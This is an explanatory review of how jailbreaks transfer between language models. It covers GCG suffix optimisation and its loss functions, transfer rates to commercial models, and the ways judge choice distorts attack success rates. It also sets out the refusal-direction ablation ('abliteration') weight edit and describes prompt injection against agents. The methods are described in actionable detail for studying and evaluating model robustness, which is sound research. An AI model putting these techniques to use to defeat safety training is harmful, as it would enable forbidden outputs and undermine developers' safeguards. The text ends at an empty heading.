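# Using Internal Representations to Make Jailbreaks Transfer Between Language Models

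## Jailbreaks, transfer and internal representations: the background

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, often asking the model to play a character without rules. Since 2023 researchers have also written programs that search for them. A jailbreak developed on one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters because companies keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of many of the most capable models private and offer only a chat window or a programming interface. An attacker who cannot look inside such a model can still develop a jailbreak on one that anyone may download, then try it on the closed model.

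Jailbreaks often fail to transfer between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, call transfer "highly inconsistent, unpredictable, and sometimes, elusive", particularly against heavily safety-tuned models. Several groups have therefore studied the vectors a model computes while turning a prompt into a reply, partly to explain why some jailbreaks transfer and partly to find ones that do.

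### How a chat model produces a reply

A tokeniser, a small program that comes with the model, first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which in a mid-sized model is a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using that vector and the vectors of all the tokens before it, so the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether "river" appeared earlier in the sentence. Researchers use "activation" and "representation" interchangeably for the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer.

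After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large amount of text. The resulting model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. A second phase, post-training, teaches it to act as an assistant. Developers train it on conversations formatted with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. The marker that opens the assistant's turn is a useful place to examine a model's activations, because by then the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun its reply. Angell and colleagues, for example,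 take their activations there.

Safety training is part of post-training. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, train it to prefer refusals to compliant answers, or do both. This adjusts the same weights that produce every other reply, and it doesn't necessarily erase what the model learnt about the forbidden subject. So the difference between requests the model will refuse and those it will answer must appear somewhere in the activations. In many open chat models, much of this difference lies along a single direction, called the refusal direction. Safety training can also be shallow. Angell and colleagues note that an attacker who can write the opening words of the model's reply can sometimes get past it.

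### Source models, target models and transfer

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a harmful request the model would refuse into a new prompt. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response to the new prompt fulfils the intent of the *original* request. A judge compares the response with the original request because the transformation can change the wording beyond recognition. Attackers have used role-play, translation into languages with little training data, odd spellings, and suffixes, which are strings of tokens added to the end of the request. Suffix optimisation searches for such a string automatically, and the standard method is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), introduced in 2023.

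The attacker develops the transformation on a source model, also called the surrogate, and then tries it on a target model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this a direct attack if the two models are the same and a transfer attack if they differ. Xu and colleagues give two measures of transfer. The first is the success rate on the target, η, for prompts developed on the source. The second is the transfer ratio, γ = η/α, where α is the success rate on the source. If a set of suffixes succeeds on 80% of attempts against the source and 20% against the target, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio needs to be read together with the raw rates, because an attack that succeeds 4% of the time on both models has a ratio of 1 but is nearly useless.

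An attack is universal if the same string works across many different requests on one model. Universality is separate from transfer, but the two are easy to confuse because attackers usually want both. A suffix can unlock a hundred requests on the source model and none on any other model, or it can transfer to five models but work for only one request.

### Why access decides whether transfer matters

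A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute its activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in the input would change the output). A black-box attacker can only send text and read the replies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and would class an attacker who has the weights but not the training data as "gray-box". Most attacks on downloadable models would be gray-box by this definition, since developers seldom release the training data, but jailbreak researchers call them white-box.

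Gradient-based search needs a model's weights, so an attacker who wants to use it against a closed model has to run the search on a surrogate and hope that the resulting prompt also works on the target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) treats such prompts as a separate class, "white-box transferable attacks", and includes them in a black-box threat model because, although producing them requires access to some model's internals, using them requires only the ability to send the target text. They also have a practical advantage, since the attacker can do all the trial and error offline and send the target only the finished prompt.

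Closed models can also be attacked without transfer. Some black-box methods have a second language model rewrite the request after each refusal, which requires no gradients from a surrogate model. However, methods that compute with the target's own activations cannot be used on a closed model.

An attacker who has a model's weights does not need transfer, because they can optimise a jailbreak against that model directly. According to *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defences, open weights give an adversary "effectively unbounded offline compute against the safeguards" in the model. The attacker can also edit the model instead of prompting it. One such edit, popularly called abliteration, removes refusal with a single change to the weights and no further training. The refusal policy of an open model therefore has to survive a user who can inspect and modify the activations or weights, as *Does Representation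 Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) sets out.

### Changing activations, and using them to find text

Researchers use activations in attacks in two quite different ways, and a harmless case shows the difference best. Suppose someone wants a model to reply in valid JSON, a strict format for structured data. One way is activation steering. *AdaSteer* (2025) gives the usual recipe: collect activations on examples that show the desired behaviour and on examples that do not, take the difference as a steering vector *v*, and during each run add a multiple of it to the activation *h* at a chosen layer:

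*h′* = *h* + λ*v*

The number λ sets the strength. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that this kind of steering raises the share of valid JSON in a model's output. But the method produces a vector and a place to insert it, which nobody can type into a chat window. The vector is also specific to the model it came from, since another model may use vectors of a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same numbers may not represent the same thing.

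The same person could instead leave the model unchanged and search for a sentence that, when placed in the prompt, pushes the activations in the direction of *v*. Because the activations only guide the search, anyone can try the resulting sentence on any model, including one whose internals they can't see, though it may have no effect there.

If the JSON is replaced with a forbidden request, these become the two kinds of attack, which differ in what the attacker has when the optimisation ends. A **representation-space attack** produces vectors to insert into the model or changes to the vectors already there. A **representation-guided text attack** produces ordinary text, which it finds by optimising a model's activations.

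Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simplified model to distinguish attacks on a network's input from attacks on its representations. The network computes *w*·φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its representation of an input *x* and *w* is the weights that turn the representation into an output. An attack on the input adds a perturbation δ before the representation step and gives *w*·φ(*x* + δ). An attack on the representation adds it afterwards and gives *w*·(φ(*x*) + δ). Two models that learnt similar behaviour from similar text may respond alike to the same altered input even if their internal vectors are very different, but there is no reason to expect the same when a vector from one model is added to another. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on representations do not unless the two models'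 representations align geometrically. On this account, text that an attacker found with the help of activations is still an attack on the input.

Soft prompts look like a borderline case. A soft prompt sits at the start of the input, where an ordinary prompt would, but it consists of freely optimised vectors that need not correspond to any real tokens. The attacker therefore has to bypass the tokeniser, which requires white-box access. Gupta and colleagues treat soft prompts as the representation-space counterpart of GCG's suffixes, and that seems right.

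The literature's labels don't reliably separate attacks that change a model's activations from attacks that use its internal representations to write text. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) uses "representation-level attacks" for methods that manipulate activations. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, also write of weakness "at the representational level", but their optimiser uses the refusal direction to choose a text suffix. A survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), *SoK*, puts both kinds under the heading "Representation-Aware Optimization". The group includes a method that deletes a direction from the activations and one that uses attention scores (a measure of how strongly tokens influence one another inside the model) to write a misleading dialogue history. Mia and colleagues list "weaker transfer to closed-source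 models" among the limitations of the whole group. "Weaker" is an understatement for the first method, because a direction cannot be deleted from a closed model's activations at all, whereas anyone can send the dialogue history to a closed model as text.

### Attack success rates and who counts the successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a specified judge counts as successful. The judge is nearly always a program, because hiring experts to read thousands of responses is too expensive. Three kinds of program are common.

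*Refusal-phrase matching* takes the least computation of the methods for judging whether a jailbreak worked. A program searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a success. It does not distinguish a useful answer from gibberish.

A *safety classifier* is a model trained to label responses. Some researchers have used classifiers built for toxicity or content moderation, which don't directly measure whether a response fulfils a harmful request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a response can be toxic without answering the request, or can answer it in neutral language. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark comes closer, because it takes a description of the harmful behaviour along with the response and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour.

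A *graded language-model judge* is a general-purpose model that scores each response against a written rubric. In the best-known rubric, StrongREJECT, the judge decides whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

*z* = (1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2)/8

so a refusal always scores 0, and an answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. To get an ASR out of this, researchers still have to pick a cut-off.

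*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters. The study ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and applied a judge of each kind, with 0.5 as the cut-off for the graded one. The table gives averages over the three models for four of the attacks, with the unaltered requests for comparison.

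| Attack | Refusal-phrase matching | Safety classifier | Graded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| GCG suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation comes first of all eight attacks under phrase matching and last under the graded judge. When Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of the responses from one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal and no help either. It would be convenient if the graded judge were just a stricter version of the classifier, so that a reader could mentally mark one set of figures down to match the other. But the classifier gives nested fiction nothing at all where the graded judge gives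 it more than a third, and for translation the gap runs the other way. No conversion factor exists. (The graded judge is not the last word: Nguyen and colleagues ran the rubric on a different model from the original one and did not validate it separately, and the three procedures also chose differently among multiple responses to the same request.)

Comparisons with human labels show that phrase matching is the least reliable kind of judge. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), three experts labelled 100 responses. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority label 92.0% of the time, and phrase matching agreed 62.0% of the time. Phrase matching wrongly counted 53.2% of the failed attempts as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. On similar responses, an attack that never worked would still show an ASR above 50%. Mu tested six more elaborate judges on 400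 labelled responses and found that the StrongREJECT rubric agreed with people 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. But language-model judges are not all reliable. On a harder set without refusals, more than a third of the successes reported by one widely used judge were false.

The number of attempts also matters. Many papers count a request as broken if any of several responses is judged a success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 a hundred times without any jailbreak. Half of the requests had at least one successful response under the graded judge, compared with none when the model answered each request once.

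Chouldechova and colleagues liken the resulting confusion to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. They argue that attack success rates should be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures success accurately enough in each case. Rates from separate jailbreak papers often fail the first condition because the papers use different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. For transfer, the most useful evidence comes from experiments that test the source and target models on the same requests, with the same judge and the same number of attempts.

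## Suffix optimisation and its record on other models

GCG drew wide attention because *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) found that suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems. Later experiments found much less transfer, especially to models with stronger safety training.

### How GCG finds a suffix

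GCG changes only the suffix, not the harmful request. Zou and colleagues scored each suffix by how likely it made the model to begin with an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun its reply this way usually goes on to give the answer. They didn't use the probability of a particular harmful answer because any request has many possible answers, and the attacker would have to write one out for each request. The opening includes the restatement because a suffix that aimed only at the word "Sure" could succeed by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

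Let *x* be the request, *s* the suffix and *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ the tokens of the desired opening. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

*L*(*s*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *s*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

which falls as the model gives the opening a higher probability.

The search is difficult because tokens are discrete. An attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token, and checking each one means running the model. GCG uses gradients to avoid most of these runs. For each position in the suffix, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would change the loss. These estimates are rough because swapping a token is not a small change, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It picks swaps at random from the shortlist,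 runs the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The method is called "greedy" because it takes the best swap available at each step, even if a worse one would lead to a lower loss later.

An earlier algorithm, AutoPrompt, worked in almost the same way but chose one position before looking for a swap. GCG considers all positions at once, which made it much more effective. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt.

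To make a suffix universal, the attacker searches for one that lowers the total loss over several requests. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. To encourage transfer, they also summed the losses over several source models, which had to share a tokeniser because gradients over different vocabularies cannot be summed. The hope is that a suffix that works on several models depends less on the quirks of any one of them. Pooling requests and models may not be essential, since the later IRIS study found that some suffixes optimised for one request on one model also transfer.

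### The transfer results of 2023

Zou and colleagues developed two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models, open chat models trained on conversations with ChatGPT. They developed a third on the same pair plus two models from Guanaco, another open family. Each search used 25 harmful requests, and the test used 388 others. The paper's text reports success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 (Google's model at the time) and 2.1% on Claude 2. Its results table gives somewhat lower figures for the two GPT models.

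| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin affirmatively | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
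| Any of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The well-known figures are in the last row, where a request counts as broken if any of four suffixes worked: the three short ones or the long one made by joining them. PaLM-2's replies varied from run to run, so Zou and colleagues collected eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. That allows up to 32 replies per request, while the GPT and Claude models gave one reply to each suffix. A single suffix would have succeeded on about a third of requests to GPT-4, well above the 8% that it answered with no suffix.

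Optimising a suffix on all four source models, instead of only the Vicuna models, made it far more successful on Claude 1 but slightly less successful on GPT-4. Joining suffixes together raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 and lowered it on GPT-4, which often replied that it did not understand the input.

Zou and colleagues suspected that their choice of source models had raised the attack's success rate on GPT. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and earlier work on image classifiers had shown that attacks transfer unusually well between a model and its imitator. They also noted that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter some requests before the model saw them, which may partly explain the attack's low success rate there. They told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected their examples to stop working.

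### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment on a wider range of targets in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They call a suffix a "trigger", and "universal" in the title means transferring to every model. The 2025 journal version has a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

They optimised three suffixes on each of three sets of source models from the 2023 paper and tried them on 13 open models. They judged success with Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, instead of phrase matching. They reported how much adding the suffix increased the success rate, so that a model that already answered harmful requests would not look like a case of transfer. The test was lenient because it reused the 25 requests from the search, so it measured transfer to new models but not to new requests.

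Transfer was still uneven. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B but did poorly on OpenChat-3.5, a model of similar size. Results were weakest on the six models in the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Their developers had used preference optimisation for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. On three of the six, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average increase was zero.

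Meade and colleagues also tried optimising suffixes on well-protected models, which might produce stronger suffixes than weakly protected ones do. They used the six models as sources, both singly and in pairs, and found no consistent transfer, not even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Often the suffixes had little success even on the models they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat alone raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models together got no harmful reply from either.

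Meade and colleagues found that models that had learnt to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating example replies, were much easier to attack than preference-optimised ones. Across the fine-tuned models they studied, GCG found working suffixes in fewer steps and with higher success rates, and suffixes from other models transferred more easily. Most suffixes optimised on fine-tuned models also worked on new requests from five benchmarks. The researchers trained one of these models, a copy of the Llama 2 base model, on conversations that included replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without any attack, it gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests across the same benchmarks, compared with 0.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Another Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on a dataset with a few hundred safety examples, gave harmful replies to 2.1%. How often a model refuses plain harmful requests is therefore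 a poor guide to how it will respond to an optimised suffix.

It is less clear whether preference optimisation itself makes the difference. Some comparisons hold the base model fixed, which rules out a few alternative explanations, but Meta also put far more data and effort into the safety of Llama 2's chat models than went into a few hundred examples.

These findings do not contradict the 2023 measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that work on the preference-optimised models, but they do not deny that such suffixes exist.

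### A 2026 test on agents

The most recent figures come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), which used GCG for prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. A jailbreaker is usually the user and wants the model to write something forbidden, whereas a prompt injector hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email, and wants the agent to carry it out. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the unauthorised action in a simulated workplace. A program could check this directly, so the results don't depend on a judge's reading of a reply. The attack placed optimised tokens on both sides of the hidden instruction, so it was not strictly a suffix.

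Hofer and colleagues optimised injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them on seven other models. They ran a separate search for each task and also one search that pooled many tasks.

| Model | Separate searches | Pooled search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
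| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the success rate was about 25–36% on the two ordinary models and 22% on the one that reasons at length before acting. It was mostly far lower outside the family. Pooling seems to have helped transfer. For Qwen3-32B, the transfer ratio (success on the target divided by success on the source) was 0.76 for the pooled search and 0.40 for the separate searches.

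The transfer test included only injections that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. Across all 80 task combinations, GCG succeeded on that model just 23–24% of the time, so an attacker who could not choose favourable tasks should expect less transfer than the table indicates. GPT-5's low rate partly reflects its resistance to injections in general, as well as what the suffixes lost in transfer. When Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly, using another language model to rewrite the injection in response to GPT-5's behaviour, they succeeded only 4.7% of the time. They also used only one source model, and pooling several might work better.

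### Fitting the suffix to one exact opening

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for poor transfer: GCG's loss rewards one exact opening, including its punctuation and layout, although a model can comply with a request in many other ways. The usual format also differs between models. Llama 3 tends to put the heading of a first step in bold after a blank line, and Llama 2 does neither. A suffix that has to force Llama 3 into an unfamiliar format is therefore optimised for a problem specific to Llama 3. Even after GCG had succeeded on that model, its loss remained well above the range for the model's ordinary replies, which suggests that the prescribed opening was still unnatural for the model.

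Yang and colleagues made two main changes to the objective. They stated the desired opening explicitly in the prompt, so the optimised tokens did not have to produce it alone, and they computed the loss only on the first few tokens of the opening. They also moved the optimised string in front of the request. They searched with 20 requests, tested on 200 and used the HarmBench classifier as judge. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the source, average success on seven target models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, and success on the source itself rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source, average transfer rose from 20.5% to 49.9%.

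The averages combine two groups of targets with very different results. With Llama 3 as the source, the mean success rate on the four models that Yang and colleagues describe as more weakly defended (Qwen2, Yi, Vicuna and GPT-3.5) rose from 30% to 77%. On the other three (Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4), it rose from 3% to 15%. The rate on GPT-4 was 13.5% with one source and 16.7% with the other, and prompts developed on Llama 2 worked on Llama 3 only 5.2% of the time. The method made a real improvement on the well-defended models, but most attempts on them still failed.

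Most of the gain came from putting the opening in the prompt. That change alone raised the average transfer of suffixes optimised on Llama 3 to 44.8%, while shortening the loss alone left it at 14.1%, slightly below plain GCG. So part of what transfers may be an ordinary instruction that any chat model can follow. The instruction probably needs the optimised tokens to work well, though, since Zou and colleagues tried a similar one by itself and got 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and 13.1% on GPT-4.

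Computing the loss on fewer tokens helped more on a well-defended target. With the opening already in the prompt, computing the loss on all of it instead of the first few tokens cut success on Llama 2 from 21.0% to under 5%. Success on the source model, Llama 3, also fell, to 51.0% in one comparison and 71.8% in another, but by a much smaller proportion. This is fairly direct evidence of overfitting, because the extra tokens reduced success more on the target than on the model that supplied the gradients.

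### Searches that end in a poor suffix

GCG can also fail because it gets stuck at a local optimum, a suffix that no single swap improves even though much better ones exist. A 2023 result suggests this happens. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues succeeded on 56% of requests when they optimised a separate suffix for each one. A single suffix optimised for 25 requests together worked on 88% of those and on 84% of new ones. A suffix that works on many requests is also a solution for each of them, so the separate searches must have missed solutions.

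Results also vary widely between runs. In Yang and colleagues' three runs of GCG on Llama 3, the source success rate averaged 31.5%, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. The gradients may also be a poor way to choose token swaps. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient-based shortlist with random swaps, success on Qwen3-4B was about 33%, compared with about 25% for standard GCG on the same tasks. They tested prompt injection, so the result might not hold for jailbreaks.

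A better search would still need a loss that ranks suffixes correctly, and GCG's loss often doesn't. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) sampled suffixes throughout a GCG run and found that the one with the lowest loss was not the most successful. They attribute this to the loss weighting every token of the opening equally, even though the first token matters most.

For example, suppose the desired opening has ten tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each later one 0.99. With suffix B, it gives all ten a probability of 0.7. The loss is about 3.1 for A and 3.6 for B, so GCG selects A. But if the software always picks the most likely token, the reply under B begins with the desired opening, while the reply under A begins with something else, quite possibly a refusal, and the high probabilities of the later tokens have no effect.

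Zhou and colleagues changed the loss in two ways. They gave more weight to the early tokens, and they added a term that penalises common refusal phrases:

*L*(*s*) = *L*_affirm(*s*) + α*L*_refuse(*s*)

where α sets the balance between the two. The reasoning behind the second term is that refusals use a small stock of phrases, whereas harmful answers can take almost any form, so refusals make an easier target for a loss function. On Llama 2 the new loss beat GCG's in both the average run and the best run, under phrase matching and under the HarmBench classifier. Zhou and colleagues plot these gains as curves and do not state them as single figures. On Vicuna and Mistral both methods already succeeded nearly every time, which left no room for improvement. These comparisons all concern the model on which the search ran. They show that the objective was holding GCG back there, and leave open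 how much of the improvement carries over to other models.

### Dependence on the source model

A suffix can also become too specific to its source model. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models levelled off. Stopping earlier would have given a suffix that transferred better, even though it fitted the source models less well.

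In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much influence a suffix loses when it is transferred to another model. They asked a model to complete a sentence about the intent of a request, removed the words of the request one at a time, and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. The size of the change gives each word's share of influence. In their example on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two words that conveyed the harmful intent together had 58% of the influence. When a GCG suffix was added, it had 63% and the two words had about 15%. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffix had 35%, the two words had about 26%, and the model refused.

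The order of the suffix's tokens also mattered, since swapping the suffix's two halves reduced its influence on the source model from 63% to 40%. Lin and colleagues conclude that a GCG suffix depends on interactions between its tokens that are specific to the source model's weights. The example is consistent with that conclusion, but it shows only that influence and refusal changed together, and the influence measure might not capture what makes a model refuse. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) identifies three properties that correlate strongly with transfer.

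As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF), which uses no suffix. It replaces neutral words in the request with similar ones until influence is spread more evenly across the sentence, and rejects any replacement that changes the overall meaning too much. The source model doesn't have to be a chatbot. In the main experiments it was BERT-Large, a 2018 model that fills in missing words.

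In the reported tests on 520 requests, GCG suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 1.4% of the time against Llama-2-13B-Chat and 27.2% against GPT-4, while PiF reached 100% and 97.7%. These rates count a response as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase. When GPT-4 also had to judge the response harmful, PiF's rate against GPT-4 fell to 63.6%. For this judgement, GPT-4 was given the response without the request. Because PiF rewords requests, a harmful-sounding reply might not answer the original question, and this check could not detect that. On a separate harmfulness scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5, GPT-4's responses averaged 2.53 with PiF and 1.80 with GCG.

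Lin and colleagues also allowed PiF to revise each request over several queries, with an average of three to five per successful attack, and treated a single query as a separate, stricter test. Their headline rates are therefore for an easier task than sending one finished prompt to an unfamiliar model. PiF may well transfer better than GCG, since it did so on every target they tested, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

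The GCG baselines differ too much between papers to compare these remedies across them. Zou and colleagues reported a 46.9% success rate on GPT-4, counting an attack as successful if any of four suffixes worked. Lin and colleagues used phrase matching to judge success and found rates of 27.2% on one set of requests and 87.0% on another. Yang and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier, and found rates of 5.8% and 6.7% for suffixes optimised on their two source models.

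## Removing the refusal direction inside a model

Someone who has a model's weights can change its activations directly, which turned out to be much simpler than searching for a suffix that influences the model only through the tokens it adds to the prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found that each had a direction in its activations whose removal led the model to answer requests it normally refused.

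### Finding the direction

The method starts from two lists of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher runs the model on every request, records the activation *x* at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

*r* = mean of *x* over harmful requests − mean of *x* over harmless requests

This is called the difference in means. Dividing *r* by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 that keeps only the direction.

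Harmful requests differ in subject, wording and length. Averaging cancels much of this variation and leaves what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack. Some of what remains may be unrelated to refusal, for example if one list contains longer sentences, so the direction needs testing before anyone calls it a refusal direction.

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues considered the positions of the chat template tokens that follow the request and kept the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusal.

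### Removing it and adding it

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation whatever part of it lies along r̂:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·r̂)r̂

The dot product *x*·r̂ measures how far *x* extends along r̂. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a mean of (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. Then *r* = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful request produces the activation (7, 6), its component along r̂ is 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9, and subtracting 9r̂ = (5.4, 7.2) leaves (1.6, −1.2). A harmless request at (3, 1) has a component of 2.6, and subtracting 2.6r̂ leaves (1.44, −1.08).

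Ablation reduces the two requests' components from 9 and 2.6 to 0, so the later layers can't use this direction to tell them apart. In this two-dimensional example, it also removes nearly every other difference between the requests. A real activation has thousands of dimensions and loses only one, so the model keeps most of its information about what the user wants. The software repeats the subtraction at every layer and token position because a later layer could otherwise add the component back.

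The same result can be had by editing the weights once. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, and the next layer reads from it. For every matrix *W* that writes to this stream, the attacker substitutes

*W*′ = *W* − r̂r̂ᵀ*W*

Because r̂ has unit length, r̂ᵀ*W*′ = 0, so the new matrix cannot write anything along r̂. If the attacker changes all the writing matrices, including the one that supplies the first vector for each token, the component along r̂ stays at zero throughout the model. This edit is called abliteration. The altered model runs on ordinary software, with no intervention while it generates a reply.

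Arditi and colleagues also tested the reverse by adding the direction to activations on harmless prompts, and models refused requests as innocent as listing the benefits of yoga. This result adds to the evidence from ablation, which might stop refusals only by damaging whatever the model needs to produce them. Such damage would not explain why adding the same vector makes a model refuse harmless requests.

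### Success rates and side effects

Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with GCG on HarmBench. On the Qwen models, the edit did about as well as GCG suffixes optimised separately for each request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 22.6% of requests with Meta's default system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and on 79.9% without it. The system prompt could therefore restore much of the refusal the edit had removed.

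Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, repeated the comparison on eight models with 159 HarmBench requests and default system prompts. Ablating a single direction beat GCG on six of the models, with success rates of 88.1% and 40.3% on Qwen2.5-3B, for example. GCG did better on Qwen-14B and on Llama-2-7B, where it succeeded 32.7% of the time and ablation never did. Piras and colleagues note that they could not reproduce the earlier 22.6%. They took activations only at the last position of the prompt and averaged over a different set of requests, so their direction may have been worse.

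Ablation has little effect on most general benchmarks. The exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores on seven models by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points. A plausible reason is that many of the questions invite a conspiracy theory or a stereotype, and answering truthfully means contradicting it, which is a little like refusing. The size of the drop also depends on how researchers find the direction. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a direction partly to leave ordinary answers unchanged, and this reduced the drop by 40% on average.

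### Every request, but only one model

Ablation sets the refusal component to zero regardless of its initial value, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the request. A suffix's tokens can change the component only indirectly, through the model's computation, and their effect depends on the request they follow. Attackers therefore usually fit a GCG suffix to one request, or optimise one suffix over many requests at once to make it universal. A direction averaged over many requests is already close to universal, and the attacker can use it on new requests without further optimisation.

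Removing the refusal direction gives the attacker an altered copy of one open model. This attack doesn't transfer the way a suffix can, because it produces no input that the attacker can send to another model. Every other model still refuses, as does everyone else's copy of the same model.

For a second open model, the attacker can find a new refusal direction with little compute. Reusing the first model's direction would require mapping it into the second model's activations. A refusal direction can also serve as the objective in a search for jailbreak text, as it does in IRIS.

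### One direction or several

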